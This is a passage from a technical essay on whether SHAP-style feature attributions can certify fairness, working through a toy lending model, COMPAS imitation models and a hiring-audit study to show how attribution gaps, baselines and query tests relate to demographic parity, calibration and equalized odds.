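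The corollary also holds for the weaker form of calibration, in which the average score minus the base rate is the same in both groups. If the recorded difference in outcomes between the groups is larger than the true difference, the attribution gaps of a model calibrated to those records will add up to the recorded difference.

### Among people with the same true outcome

The same subtraction works among repayers or non-repayers alone. Within each class, the gaps add up to the difference in average score, which class balance requires to be zero.

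Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity*, published this version for image classifiers whose last step is a weighted sum. Their proof covers the raw output of that sum, which is not a probability. The extension to any output and any efficient method is immediate. For the lender, the gaps are:

| Applicants compared | Income gap | Job gap | Sum |
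|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Those who repay | 0.175 | −0.008 | 0.167 |
| Those who do not repay | 0.175 | −0.008 | 0.167 |

The job gap is slightly negative, even though half of each group have a steady job, because 62.5% of repayers in group 0 have one, compared with 58.3% in group 1. High incomes are rarer in group 0, so its repayers' good prospects more often come from a job. Conditioning on the outcome can therefore produce a gap on a feature that is equally common in both groups.

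The theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues now applies to the sums. If a score is calibrated within groups, the base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, then class balance fails in at least one outcome class. The gaps in that class therefore have a nonzero sum, so at least one feature has a gap there. The theorem is published, but we derived this consequence for attributions ourselves.

Perfect prediction is an exception here, as it is in the original theorem. If every repayer scores 1 and everyone else scores 0, the gaps within each class add up to zero, but the individual gaps need not be zero. For example, another lender's repayers might all have either savings or a guarantor, never both, while its other applicants have neither. A score of 1 for anyone with either and 0 for everyone else would then predict repayment perfectly. If all the repayers in group 0 have savings and all those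 in group 1 have a guarantor, the gaps among repayers are −1 for savings and +1 for the guarantor.

Özbulak and colleagues measure this kind of offsetting with a cancellation ratio:

cancellation ratio = 1 − |sum of the gaps| / sum of the |gaps|.

The ratio is 0 when all the gaps point the same way and 1 when they cancel completely. Among the original lender's repayers it is 0.09. Özbulak and colleagues trained 960 models to detect malignant skin lesions or glaucoma, many of them with a penalty for unequal outputs. They selected some of the models trained with only that penalty, and in these the ratio was between 0.63 and 0.83, so most of the disparity in attributions did not show in the output. Adding a penalty on the attribution gaps lowered the ratio to between 0.29 and 0.46.

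They also report that the added penalty cut the difference in error rates between groups by 9% to 39% at similar accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the researchers picked the best setting on the test data, from 25 settings for each family of models with both penalties but only five for each family with one. Some of the improvement may come from having more tries. The "features" here are coordinates of a neural network's internal representation, so an auditor could not read them as income or employment.

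### Equal treatment implies demographic parity

In symbols, equal treatment as Mougan and colleagues define it holds if

(φ₁, …, φ_d) is independent of A,

meaning that every combination of attributions is equally common in both groups. They prove that this implies demographic parity. If the whole list of attributions is independent of the group, so is anything calculated from the list. By efficiency, adding up the list and then adding the baseline gives the score, so the score is independent of the group too.

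The proof requires the attributions of all features, but the inspector that Mougan and colleagues use leaves out the attribution of the protected attribute. This omission matters only if the model uses that attribute. Suppose a lender scored applicants on their job alone and then added 0.1 for everyone in group 1. The job attributions would be the same in both groups, so the inspector would predict group membership no better than chance, even though the scores would differ by 0.1.

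The converse fails, because attributions can differ between groups and still add up to the same distribution of scores. In an example from Mougan and colleagues, the score is the sum of two inputs. In group 0, the first input follows a bell curve centred on 2, and the second is spread evenly between −3 and −1. In group 1, the two inputs swap distributions. The sum has the same distribution in both groups, so demographic parity holds, but each input's attributions are distributed differently in the two groups.

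Mougan and colleagues print one set of attributions for this example and say that it holds for both versions of SHAP. Those values average zero for each input in each group, so even the attribution gaps would vanish and only the shapes of the distributions would differ. This is almost exactly right for conditional SHAP, because an input near 2 or −2 reveals the person's group and the conditional averages therefore already include the group's mean. Interventional SHAP instead measures each input from its pooled average of 0, which gives gaps of −4 and +4. Equal treatment fails in both cases, so their conclusion holds, but an auditor who looked only at gaps would find large ones with interventional SHAP and almost none with conditional SHAP.

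The lender's attributions cancel similarly under the earlier rule that equalizes approval rates by accepting only a third of group 1's high-income applicants. If the auditor explains the probability of approval with interventional SHAP, the gap is +0.33 for income and −0.33 for group membership. Ferrara warns about this kind of cancellation.

### The conflicts that equal treatment inherits

Since equal treatment implies demographic parity, it conflicts with everything that demographic parity conflicts with. Smola and Smola prove the conflicts for scores, and the step from there to equal treatment is our own. Suppose the base rates differ:

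- No score has both equal treatment and calibration within groups. Perfect prediction is no exception.
- If a score has equal treatment and also has the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome, it is independent of the outcome and useless for prediction.
- If only class balance holds alongside equal treatment, people who repay and people who don't get the same average score.

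An auditor might instead ask for equal treatment within each outcome class, so that repayers in both groups have the same distribution of attributions, and so do non-repayers. This implies equal error rates at every threshold. If base rates differ, a calibrated score can meet this requirement only by predicting perfectly. Requiring equal treatment both overall and within each class is even stricter. Smola and Smola prove that any set of features with both properties carries no information about the outcome. The same holds for a list of attributions, so no combination of them could help predict who will repay.

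With base rates of 0.4 and 0.6, a violation must be visible enough that the best possible inspector of a calibrated model's attributions tells the two groups apart with an AUC of at least 0.6. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.2 in the groups' average scores means that the two distributions differ by at least 0.2 in total variation, and the best AUC is at least one half plus half of that. We derived this bound ourselves. It holds even for a perfect predictor, so an AUC of 0.6 is not evidence that this lender could have done better.

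These conflicts undercut part of Mougan and colleagues' case for equal treatment. They object that demographic parity may force a model to prefer people from one group when the groups' prospects differ, and they offer equal treatment as the remedy. But any model with equal treatment also has demographic parity, so the same objection applies to equal treatment. Their example is blind review of conference papers from Germany and the United Kingdom, where they want reviewers to judge each paper on quality alone. If the quality of submissions differed between the countries, reviewers who measured quality perfectly and knew nothing else would violate equal treatment.

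Mougan and colleagues show that weakening the definition to test each feature's attributions separately loses the guarantee. Let the score be X₁ − X₂, where both inputs are fair coin flips, and let group 1 be the people whose flips match. Each attribution on its own has the same distribution in both groups, so an auditor who plots the attributions one feature at a time would see no difference between the groups. Yet everyone in group 1 scores 0 and everyone in group 0 scores 1 or −1, so a threshold of 0.5 approves half of group 0 and nobody in group 1.

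### Which output, which method, which baseline?

The lender's formula and applicants stay the same in every row of this table:

| What the auditor computes | Income gap | Job gap | The sum equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP for the score, pooled baseline | 0.20 | 0 | Difference in average scores, here also in base rates |
| SHAP for the log-odds, pooled baseline | 0.90 | 0 | Difference in average log-odds |
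| SHAP for the decision at 0.5, pooled baseline | 0.50 | 0 | Difference in approval rates |
| SHAP for the score, each group's own average as baseline | 0 | 0 | Zero for every model |
| Slopes of a local linear fit | 0 | 0 | Nothing in particular |

Software often explains a model's log-odds, log(S/(1 − S)), instead of its probability. The identity still holds, but calibration no longer determines the total, which can be zero even when base rates differ. For example, suppose everyone in group 1 scores 0.6, half of group 0 scores 0.2 and the other half scores 0.9, and all these scores are calibrated. The base rates are then 0.6 and 0.55. The log-odds of 0.2 and 0.9 are −1.386 and 2.197, so the mean log-odds is 0.405 in both groups. A model with a single input that produced these scores would have no attribution gap on the log-odds scale.

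The change of scale matters less for equal treatment. If the log-odds have the same distribution in both groups, so do the probabilities, because each can be calculated from the other. The conflicts inherited from demographic parity therefore still hold for log-odds, but the corollary about average gaps does not. The proof by Kleinberg and colleagues is also about averages of probabilities, so it does not apply to the raw outputs that Özbulak and colleagues decompose.

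When the auditor explains approval decisions, the attribution gaps add up to the difference in approval rates, which predictive parity does not determine. Suppose a lender approves applicants based on a single yes-or-no input. In each group, 25% of people have a "yes", and 70% of them would repay. Among the rest, 30% of group 0 and 57% of group 1 would repay. The base rates are again 0.4 and 0.6, predictive parity holds, and the only feature has a gap of zero. So predictive parity does not conflict with zero gaps the way calibration does.

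The impossibility does carry over to attributions within outcome classes. Among repayers, the gaps in decision attributions add up to the difference in true positive rates, and among non-repayers, to the difference in false positive rates. For the original lender, both sums are 0.4375. By Chouldechova's formula, a lender with predictive parity therefore cannot have zero gaps in both classes unless the base rates are equal or it makes no bad loans (or approves no good ones). In a simulation of 20,000 people with a calibrated score and base rates of 50% and 30%, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) found that no threshold eliminated the difference in error rates, so moving the threshold would not have removed the attribution gaps either.

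Amri-Jouidel and colleagues instead apply the Shapley value directly to an error rate or approval rate. Their feature contributions add up to the difference between groups in the rate the auditor chooses, divided by the rate of a random classifier. For the lender's approval rates this is 0.5/0.5 = 1, twice the sum in the table, so anyone comparing such figures across audits has to check the units first.

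LIME, a popular alternative to SHAP, fits a simple formula to the model's outputs around one person. The survey by Popoola and Sheppard explains that the fit gives more weight to nearby points and penalises complexity. LIME lacks the efficiency property, so its coefficients need not add up to the score minus a common baseline. If an analyst fits the lender's model this way on its original inputs, with no complexity penalty, every applicant gets the same coefficients, 0.4 and 0.2. The gaps between groups are then zero, while the scores are calibrated and the base rates differ. These coefficients correctly show that the lender applies the same weights to everyone, but this is not what SHAP measures, and the proof that equal treatment implies demographic parity does not cover it.

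Other attribution methods also have SHAP's efficiency property, however. One is integrated gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each input on the way from a baseline to the person's values. Another is the equal surplus value, one of the faster alternatives that Amri-Jouidel and colleagues recommend. For the same output and baseline, SHAP and these two methods give the same total, even when they divide it differently among the inputs.

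**Group-specific baselines.** If each group's baseline is its own average score, the summed gap is zero for any model, as it was for the lender. A lender that subtracted 0.1 from every score in group 0 would get the same attributions as one that did not, because that group's baseline would also fall by 0.1. Equal treatment measured this way no longer implies demographic parity, since each score is the baseline plus the attributions, and the two groups' baselines can differ.

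Attributions for an individual feature can also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with the model. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, compare an applicant from group 0 who earns $60,000 with one from group 1 who earns $62,000. The average incomes of the groups are $50,000 and $55,000. If each income is measured from the group's average, a model that weighs income identically for both applicants gives attributions in the ratio 10 to 7, so the lower earner seems to get more credit for income. Popoola and Sheppard say the baselines account for the entire difference of 3. By their own formula, the baselines contribute 5 and the incomes −2, which strengthens their point because the baselines have reversed the sign. With $50,000 as the baseline for both, the ratio is 10 to 12. They conclude that any two people whose attributions are compared must share a baseline.

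Some researchers use separate baselines on purpose. *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation* (2026) uses the average inputs for each combination of group and true outcome as a baseline, on the grounds that a single baseline can obscure what is typical of a group. An attribution describes how a person differs from a typical group member who had the same outcome. This comparison can be useful, but it cannot show whether the groups' scores differ.

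The impossibility returns when a model is trained to give the same explanation from either group's baseline. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard derive such a training penalty for a linear model, which is the sum over features of [weight × difference between the groups' average inputs, among people with the same outcome]². For the lender, the terms in brackets are the gaps among repayers from the first table, 0.175 and −0.008. We infer from this that a linear model calibrated within groups cannot bring the penalty to zero in both outcome classes when base rates differ, unless it predicts perfectly.

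### Other impossibility results for explanations

Some results about explanations resemble the fairness theorems but do not depend on base rates. Smola and Smola's main theorem is that no finite list of comparisons between group averages can certify that two groups' data are alike. Attribution gaps are comparisons of this kind, one for each feature. So if the groups' inputs differ in any way, an auditor who finds only zero gaps has still missed a difference, even when the base rates are equal. The coin-flip example shows that this difference can matter a great deal, but it can also be irrelevant, because the theorem covers every difference in the inputs, including those that never affect a score. Caraker and colleagues' theorem on feature rankings is less closely related to the fairness theorems, since it concerns retrained models and does not involve groups.

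Popoola and Sheppard's survey also argues that explanation methods which only query a model can never certify that its reasoning is fair. The proof relies on a model that behaves fairly on the inputs the method tries and unfairly on the people it decides about. This is possible because methods such as interventional SHAP run the model on invented combinations of inputs. The proof assumes deception rather than unequal base rates, and the attribution-gap identity limits what that deception can hide. If the auditor explains the scores of real applicants and uses their average as the baseline, the sum of the gaps depends only on scores the lender gave. A dishonest lender could move the 0.20 from income to a harmless-looking feature, but could not hide the total.

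## Does an attribution show whether a model relies on a protected attribute?

The attribution-gap identity constrains only the sum of the gaps, but auditors often care about one feature. If race or sex is among a model's inputs, its attribution seems to measure directly how much the model relies on it. Jain and colleagues interpret it this way and use SHAP values to define counterparts to three fairness criteria. Their counterpart to demographic parity requires the protected attribute's mean absolute SHAP value to be negligible. Their counterpart to equalized odds requires the attribute's SHAP values to have similar distributions in all groups among people with the same true outcome. Their counterpart to equal opportunity requires this only among people whose true outcome is favourable.

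These conditions can fail in both directions. Add group membership to the lender's formula with weight zero, and compare this lender with another that uses the same formula but subtracts 0.2 from the score of everyone in group 1:

| Lender | Difference in average scores | Mean absolute attribution of group, interventional SHAP | Mean absolute attribution of group, conditional SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
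| Original formula | 0.20 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Subtracts 0.2 from group 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Under interventional SHAP, the original lender passes the condition for demographic parity even though its approval rates differ by 50 percentage points between groups. The lender that equalizes average scores fails the condition, and so does the earlier rule that accepts only a third of group 1's high-income applicants, although that rule's approval rates are equal. Conditional SHAP gives nonzero values for both lenders in the table, so an auditor cannot use it to tell which of them has the gap in average scores.

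The condition for equalized odds has the same problem. The original lender's group attributions are all zero, so they have the same distribution among repayers in both groups, yet the true positive rate is twice as high in group 1. The lending rule with equal error rates is more lenient towards group 0, so if an auditor explains its probability of approval, group membership gets a positive attribution for everyone in group 0 and a negative one for everyone in group 1, although equalized odds holds exactly.

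Mougan and colleagues identify a case in which the condition for demographic parity is correct. The model must be linear, and all its inputs, including the protected attribute, must be independent of one another. The attribute's SHAP value is then zero for everyone only if its weight is zero. Because no other input carries information about the group, the scores have the same distribution in all groups only if that weight is zero. But the independence assumption rules out the proxies that auditors are looking for.

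Their counterexample drops the independence. In a simple version, an input X takes the values −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally often, the protected attribute is X², and the model's output is X. The attribute is therefore 1 for half of the people and 4 for the other half. Interventional SHAP gives the attribute zero because the model doesn't use it. Conditional SHAP could detect the original lender's use of a proxy, but it also gives zero here. It compares average outputs, and X averages zero in both groups. Yet if the model approves people whose output is above 1.5, it approves half of those whose attribute is 4 and nobody whose attribute is 1.

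### What can an imitation of a model show?

Jain and colleagues trained a model to predict from ProPublica's data whether COMPAS had rated a defendant low risk. Its AUC was 0.83, so when comparing a defendant COMPAS had rated low risk with one it had rated higher, the model ranked them in the wrong order about one time in six. Race had about five times the attribution of randomized race, and being white raised the predicted chance of a low-risk rating.

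This shows that the imitation uses race, but COMPAS may not. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) describes COMPAS as known not to rely explicitly on race, though it may depend on race through proxies.

The lending example shows how an imitation can go wrong. Suppose an auditor has the original lender's scores and knows each applicant's group and job, but not their income. The best possible imitation predicts the average score for each combination of group and job, which is

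0.3 + 0.2 × (group 1) + 0.2 × (steady job).

Group membership now has a mean absolute attribution of 0.10, the same as for the lender that subtracts 0.2 from group 1. The imitation uses group membership to make up for the missing income, although the original lender does not use it.

The data on COMPAS omit many of its inputs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, point out that COMPAS draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire. Even after adding court records to ProPublica's data, they had none of the 12 items on work and education or the ten on substance abuse. One missing item is how hard it is for the defendant to find a job above minimum wage. If the answers differ by race, a model trained to imitate COMPAS can use race in their place.

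Rudin and colleagues also tested how much race helps to predict COMPAS scores. They subtracted their estimate of the effect of age from two COMPAS scores, then predicted the remainder with four kinds of model, with and without race. Race reduced the error in all eight comparisons, but only by 1.5% to 3%. They conclude that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are taken into account. Race could also reduce the error because it correlates with the missing answers, so the small improvement doesn't show whether COMPAS uses race. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that an imitation of a model can perform almost identically to the original and still use completely different features.

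Imitations can work when the data are complete. Jain and colleagues took the technique from *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2017), which tested it on models whose inputs were known. One was a simple score that predicted whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon, using three features with weights of 3, 1 and 1. The imitation recovered these weights and gave all other features zero. Another was a Chicago police score for the risk of involvement in a shooting. The police said this score used eight of the 16 features in the data. The imitation gave importance to those eight and none to the others, which included race and sex.

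For COMPAS, by contrast, none of Tan and colleagues' imitations had a typical error below about 2 points on the ten-point scale, and adding 3,000 defendants reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98. They also devised a check for whether a model uses predictive information that the auditor lacks. If it does, the people whose scores are hard to imitate should also be people whose outcomes are hard to predict. Errors in imitating scores and in predicting outcomes were correlated at 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS, but hardly at all for the other three scores they studied. An auditor can run this check before interpreting an imitation's attributions.

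### Why one person's attribution can be uninformative

An auditor with access to the real model avoids these problems. But a feature's attribution for a given person may still provide no information about how the model responds to that feature, as Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*.

An auditor can treat this question as a hypothesis test. For an applicant aged 40, the null hypothesis is that the score would stay the same if the applicant were up to five years older or younger, and the alternative is that it would rise with age over that range. The auditor sees only this applicant's attributions and decides whether to reject the null hypothesis. The decision may be partly random. Specificity is the lowest probability of keeping the null hypothesis across all models whose score stays flat, and sensitivity is the lowest probability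 of rejecting it across all models whose score rises.

An auditor who ignores the attributions and rejects with probability τ has a specificity of 1 − τ and a sensitivity of τ. These add up to 1. The theorem is that no test based on the attributions can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

It applies to any attribution method that has the efficiency property and is linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of functions of one input each, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. There are also two assumptions about the model and the data:

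- The input is continuous, and the baseline population includes people outside the range in question, here younger than 35 or older than 45.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to include models that behave as hypothesised within the range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size qualify.

The proof uses models that depend only on age. By efficiency, the attribution of age is the applicant's score minus the average score. The average depends partly on people far from 40, so changing the model for those people changes the attribution without affecting how the model responds near 40. If there is no limit on the outputs, any response near 40 can occur with any attribution. A model that is flat near 40 and one that rises there can therefore both give age an attribution of zero. An auditor who sees zero must reject with the same probability h in both cases,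 so specificity is at most 1 − h and sensitivity is at most h.

Three simple models show the effect. Suppose applicants' ages are spread evenly from 20 to 60:

| Score by age | Effect of being five years older or younger than 40 | Average score | Attribution of age at 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 at every age | None | 0.50 | 0 |
| Rises by 0.01 a year, from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.05 up or down | 0.50 | 0 |
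| 0.5 up to age 45, then falls by 0.02 a year | None | 0.44 | +0.06 |

The second model scores people only by age, but age gets an attribution of zero for a 40-year-old applicant. In the third model, age gets a positive attribution for the same applicant, although being a few years older or younger would not change the score.

### Is the worst case typical?

A worst-case theorem could rest on models that nobody would train, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at average performance. They first proved a result for the family of curves a·xⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution. More than a quarter of the time, the sign of the attribution did not match whether the curve was rising or falling at the point they studied.

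They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. For 20 examples per dataset, they raised and lowered numerical features by up to 10% of their range and recorded how each network responded. They then tried to predict from the attributions whether raising a feature raises the output and whether the output is sensitive to that feature at all.

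SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the example, such as its slope, sometimes did much better. On images, every method was close to random guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues add that, without strong knowledge of the data and the model, one cannot know in advance which method will work.

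This is strong evidence against using SHAP to tell an applicant which way to change an input. It is less relevant to whether a model uses race. Bilodeau and colleagues cite work by Jain and colleagues as an example of the kind of test they studied, but that work compared two racial groups, and the theorem assumes a continuous input. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values, which excludes an attribute with only two. Their experiments also left out categorical features. The theorem therefore applies more directly to age, income or length of credit history.

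The theorem does not apply in several other cases. If the model is linear, all the methods tested recover its behaviour exactly. If the auditor asks only about very small changes, the model's slope gives the right answer, though SHAP still may not. The theorem also covers only tests that use one person's attributions, while an auditor usually has attributions for thousands of people. In the age example, each person's attribution is their score minus the same average, so plotting everyone's attributions against age reproduces the whole model, apart from a constant.

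### Zero for everyone

Checking a feature's attributions across the whole population helps, but it doesn't always show whether the model relies on that feature. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) show that a model can depend on a feature whose interventional SHAP value is zero for everyone in the data. They constructed a model with two inputs whose real combinations all lie on a ring. One input's SHAP value is zero everywhere on the ring, although the output varies with that input. This is possible because interventional SHAP also runs the model on combinations away from the ring, and they chose the outputs there so that the terms in the SHAP calculation cancel.

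They then prove that the inference is valid if the auditor includes the combinations that don't occur. A model ignores a feature across all combinations of input values if and only if the feature's exact SHAP value is zero for every one of those combinations. In the lending example, all eight combinations of group, income and job occur among real applicants. An interventional value of zero for everyone therefore does prove that the formula ignores group membership. (It still says nothing about the difference of 0.20 in average scores.)

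For real data, Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend shuffling each column separately before computing SHAP values, which creates the missing combinations of feature values. This works with existing software and also gives a guarantee when the SHAP values are small but not zero. Suppose the model has d inputs, its outputs lie between 0 and 1, and the feature's mean absolute SHAP value on the shuffled data is at most ε. Then some model that ignores the feature has a mean squared difference from the audited model of less than d²ε.

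In practice this guarantee is weak, so a small SHAP value is much weaker evidence than an exact zero. With ten inputs and ε = 0.01, the value Jain and colleagues found for randomized race, the bound is 1. A model that always outputs 0.5 is within 0.25 of any model on this measure, so a bound of 1 is uninformative. To guarantee a typical difference of 0.05 or less, ε would have to be 0.000025.

### Changing an input and running the model again

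A query test is more direct. The auditor changes an input, runs the model again and sees whether the output changes. For an attribute with two values, this takes two runs per person.

Changing an applicant's group never changes the original lender's score. For the lender that subtracts 0.2 from group 1's scores, it changes every score by 0.2 but changes the decision only for applicants with a high income and no steady job. These applicants make up 12.5% of group 0 and 37.5% of group 1, or a quarter of all applicants.

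Attributions less clearly identify the people whose decisions depend on group membership. If the auditor explains the score, group membership gets an attribution of magnitude 0.1 for everyone. If the auditor instead uses interventional SHAP to explain the decision at the 0.5 threshold, the attribution is +0.33 or −0.25 for the quarter of people whose decisions depend on group membership, but it is still between 0.02 and 0.13 in magnitude for everyone else. For example, an applicant from group 1 with a low income and no steady job gets −0.04 for group membership, though the lender would refuse this applicant in either group.

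*ReasonX* (2026) tests for discrimination by querying whether changing only one or more sensitive features can change the decision. It treats such a change as prima facie evidence of discrimination that requires further investigation. In its experiment, sex had the largest impact, followed by age, while changing race alone never altered a prediction. For complex models, however, the method uses a simpler substitute for the model, so the problems with imitations apply there too.

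Numerical inputs require more runs, because the auditor has to try several values. Bilodeau and colleagues work out how many. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit of change in the input. An auditor wants to detect whether moving the input by up to δ can raise the output by ε or more. With n random trials, the probability of missing such an effect is at most

(1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ,

and there are no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough to detect the effect more than 90% of the time. The cost rises steeply when the auditor has to vary several inputs together, because the fraction 2ε/(Lδ) is then raised to the power of the number of inputs. For ten inputs, they estimate roughly 20,000 runs. They also prove that no method that only queries the model can do much better in the worst case.

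Query tests also seem harder to defeat. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) studied hate-speech detectors whose training penalised attributions on sensitive words. Such training could hide a bias from auditors without removing it. Attention-based explanations became much worse at revealing biased predictions, and so did those based on integrated gradients when the penalised attributions were also gradient-based. Occlusion, which is effectively a query test because it removes a word and measures the change in the output, remained reliable. So did some other attribution methods.

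### Applicants who could not exist

Changing only one input can produce an applicant who could not exist. Suppose two lenders record both sex and title, and every woman is "Ms" and every man "Mr". Their scoring models are otherwise identical, but the first subtracts 0.1 from the score of women and the second subtracts 0.1 from the score of anyone with the title "Ms". Any real applicant would get the same score from both lenders. But a query test that changes only sex will flag the first lender and clear the second, based on how they score a man with the title "Ms".

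Interventional SHAP also attributes the penalty to sex for the first lender and to title for the second. Conditional SHAP divides it equally between sex and title for both lenders. Each of these results correctly describes something, but an auditor who wants to know whether women are worse off would learn more from changing sex and title together, which flags both lenders.

In real data, few inputs are such perfect copies, and the auditor has to decide which ones, such as occupation or income, should change along with an applicant's sex. This requires a view about how these characteristics influence one another, which the auditor can't get from the model. If the auditor changes only sex, the original lender passes despite its proxy. If the auditor changes income as well, the score changes, but income is also a good predictor of repayment.

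Unrealistic inputs also make positive results harder to interpret. A model learns from real combinations of inputs, and this training may do little to determine its output for other combinations. If a decision changes only for an impossible applicant, the test shows something about the formula but may not have identified anyone the lender treated unfairly. The shuffling that Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend has the same limitation. An exact zero on shuffled data proves that the model ignores the feature, but a nonzero value may come entirely from unrealistic combinations of inputs.

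### A hiring audit without hiring data

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) compares a query test with a measure based on attributions. The query test scores each candidate as recorded, then again with the protected attributes reset to a common "privileged baseline". The difference between the two scores is the counterfactual shift. Barach counts a decision as biased if it changes when the inputs behind the attributions (sex, race and an indicator for being over 40) are reset. The size of the shift identified biased decisions with an AUC of 0.963, while the attribution measure had an AUC of 0.265, worse than chance.

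Barach explains this by the decision threshold. A candidate far below it can have a large attribution for sex and still have no chance of being hired, while a small attribution can decide the outcome for a candidate near it. For the lender that subtracts 0.2 from group 1's scores, group membership accounts for a quarter of the total size of every applicant's score attributions, so this share cannot show which applicants' decisions depend on their group.

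The explanation is sound, but the comparison is much less informative than it appears from the figures. One dataset is the census data, where an income above $50,000 stands in for a successful application, and the other is ProPublica's data on COMPAS, so neither is about hiring. Barach also trained the audited models, which are simple logistic regressions with the protected attributes among their inputs. If an employer's system left out sex and race, the auditor would have no such inputs to reset and would have to choose proxies instead.

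The test is also close to circular. A decision counts as biased if the reset moves the score across the threshold, and the best-performing measure is how far the same reset moves the score. On the COMPAS data, which have only one protected attribute, the AUC is 1.000. Barach also reports that reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts finds 55% of the candidates whom the protected attributes harmed, compared with 6% for a review by group membership. But the two runs per candidate already show which rejections would have become approvals. These are 0.9% of all decisions, so a reviewer could find every harmed candidate by checking only those.

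The comparison does not show that attributions fail in general, because the measure that did so badly was the protected attributes' share of the total attribution, not the attribution itself. If an auditor computes SHAP values for the score, using the same candidate after the reset as the baseline, the efficiency property makes them add up to exactly the counterfactual shift, so their sum would have had the same AUC of 0.963. The result depends on the choice of baseline and on whether the auditor divides by the total.

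On the census data, resetting the protected attributes changed 8.0% of all decisions. Only 0.9% of decisions went from rejection to approval, while 7.1% went from approval to rejection, which was more than half of the model's original approvals. Changes from approval to rejection should be rare if the reset puts everyone in the favoured group. One possible reason is that the audit treats people over 40 as disadvantaged, although older workers often earn more.

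The explanations the method gives candidates are also incomplete. In Barach's worked example, a rejected candidate scores 28.1 and would score 66.3 after the reset, a shift of 38.1 points after rounding. The listed contributions of sex, age and race total only 21.5 points. They come from a linear approximation of the model, so efficiency holds for the approximation but not for the score that decided the case.

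A test of the protected attribute may reveal little about a disparity, as the COMPAS results show most clearly. Resetting race changed Black defendants' scores by only 1.2 points on average, while the two groups' rates of favourable decisions differed by 27 percentage points. Correcting every decision that changed when race was reset only raised the ratio between those rates from 0.645 to 0.703. Barach attributes this to features such as prior offences, which the audit treats as legitimate but which are correlated with race.

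## Which features cause a disparity, and does the answer depend on the fairness criterion?

Resetting race in the COMPAS data left most of the gap in favourable decisions in place, so an auditor would next want to know which other features produce it. Several methods address this by dividing a fairness measure, such as the difference in average scores, among the features, much as SHAP divides one person's score. Fragkathoulas and colleagues found that most research on explaining unfairness instead looks for changes to a person's data that would reverse a decision, and that only a couple of methods use Shapley values.

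### Dividing a disparity among features

The simplest method treats each feature's attribution gap as its contribution to the disparity. Scott Lundberg, a co-creator of SHAP, proposed this method in the SHAP documentation in 2020.

*Explainability for fair machine learning*, from the same year, builds the comparison between groups into the quantity that SHAP explains. It gives each person's score f(x) a weight that depends on their group a:

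g(x, a) = f(x)/p(0) if a = 0, and −f(x)/p(1) if a = 1,

where p(a) is the group's share of the population. The value function v(S) is the average of g when the inputs in S keep the person's values, the other inputs come from the population at large, and the person's group stays fixed. Shapley values follow in the usual way, and averaging them over everyone gives each feature's contribution Φᵢ. The contributions obey a sum rule:

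Φ₁ + … + Φ_d = E[S ∣ A = 0] − E[S ∣ A = 1].

The lender's groups are equal in size, so the weights are 2 and −2. A high income has a SHAP value of +0.2, which becomes +0.4 in group 0 and −0.4 in group 1. For a low income, the signs are reversed. A quarter of group 0 and three quarters of group 1 have high incomes, so the weighted values average −0.2 in each group, and Φ is −0.2 for income. Φ is 0 for the job. These are Lundberg's attribution gaps with the sign reversed, because this formula subtracts group 1 from group 0. The two methods always agree apart from the sign, since the weight only multiplies a person's SHAP values by a constant.

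The weights are useful because they extend to other criteria. For equalized odds, the auditor computes the weights and averages only among people with the same true outcome. For conditional demographic parity, the auditor compares people who share certain "resolving variables", on which it is not considered unfair to discriminate. The lender's results depend heavily on this choice (gaps are group 1 minus group 0):

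| Whose scores the auditor compares | Income | Job | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Applicants who repay | 0.175 | −0.008 | 0.167 |
| Applicants with the same job status | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| Applicants with the same income | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under calibration there is no disparity to attribute, because at every score the same share of each group repays. So, depending on the criterion, income accounts for the whole disparity, slightly more than the whole, or nothing.

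### Where the job gap comes from

The job gap among repayers, which appears although steady jobs are equally common in both groups, comes from the way repayment depends on both inputs. If group membership affects income, the relationships are

group → income → repayment ← job.

Repayment is a collider here, a variable that two others both influence. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) explains that a path through a collider is closed until an analyst conditions on the collider. Looking only at repayers conditions on repayment, so it links job to income, and through income to group.

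For low-income applicants, a steady job doubles the chance of repaying, from 0.2 to 0.4. For high-income applicants, it raises the chance by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8. Two thirds of low-income repayers therefore have a steady job, compared with four sevenths of high-income repayers. Low-income applicants make up 56% of the repayers in group 0 but 12.5% in group 1, so steady jobs are more common among group 0's repayers. Among repayers with the same income, the two groups have steady jobs at the same rate. The rates would also match among all repayers if a job multiplied the chance of repaying by the same factor at every income, but they would still differ among people who don't repay.

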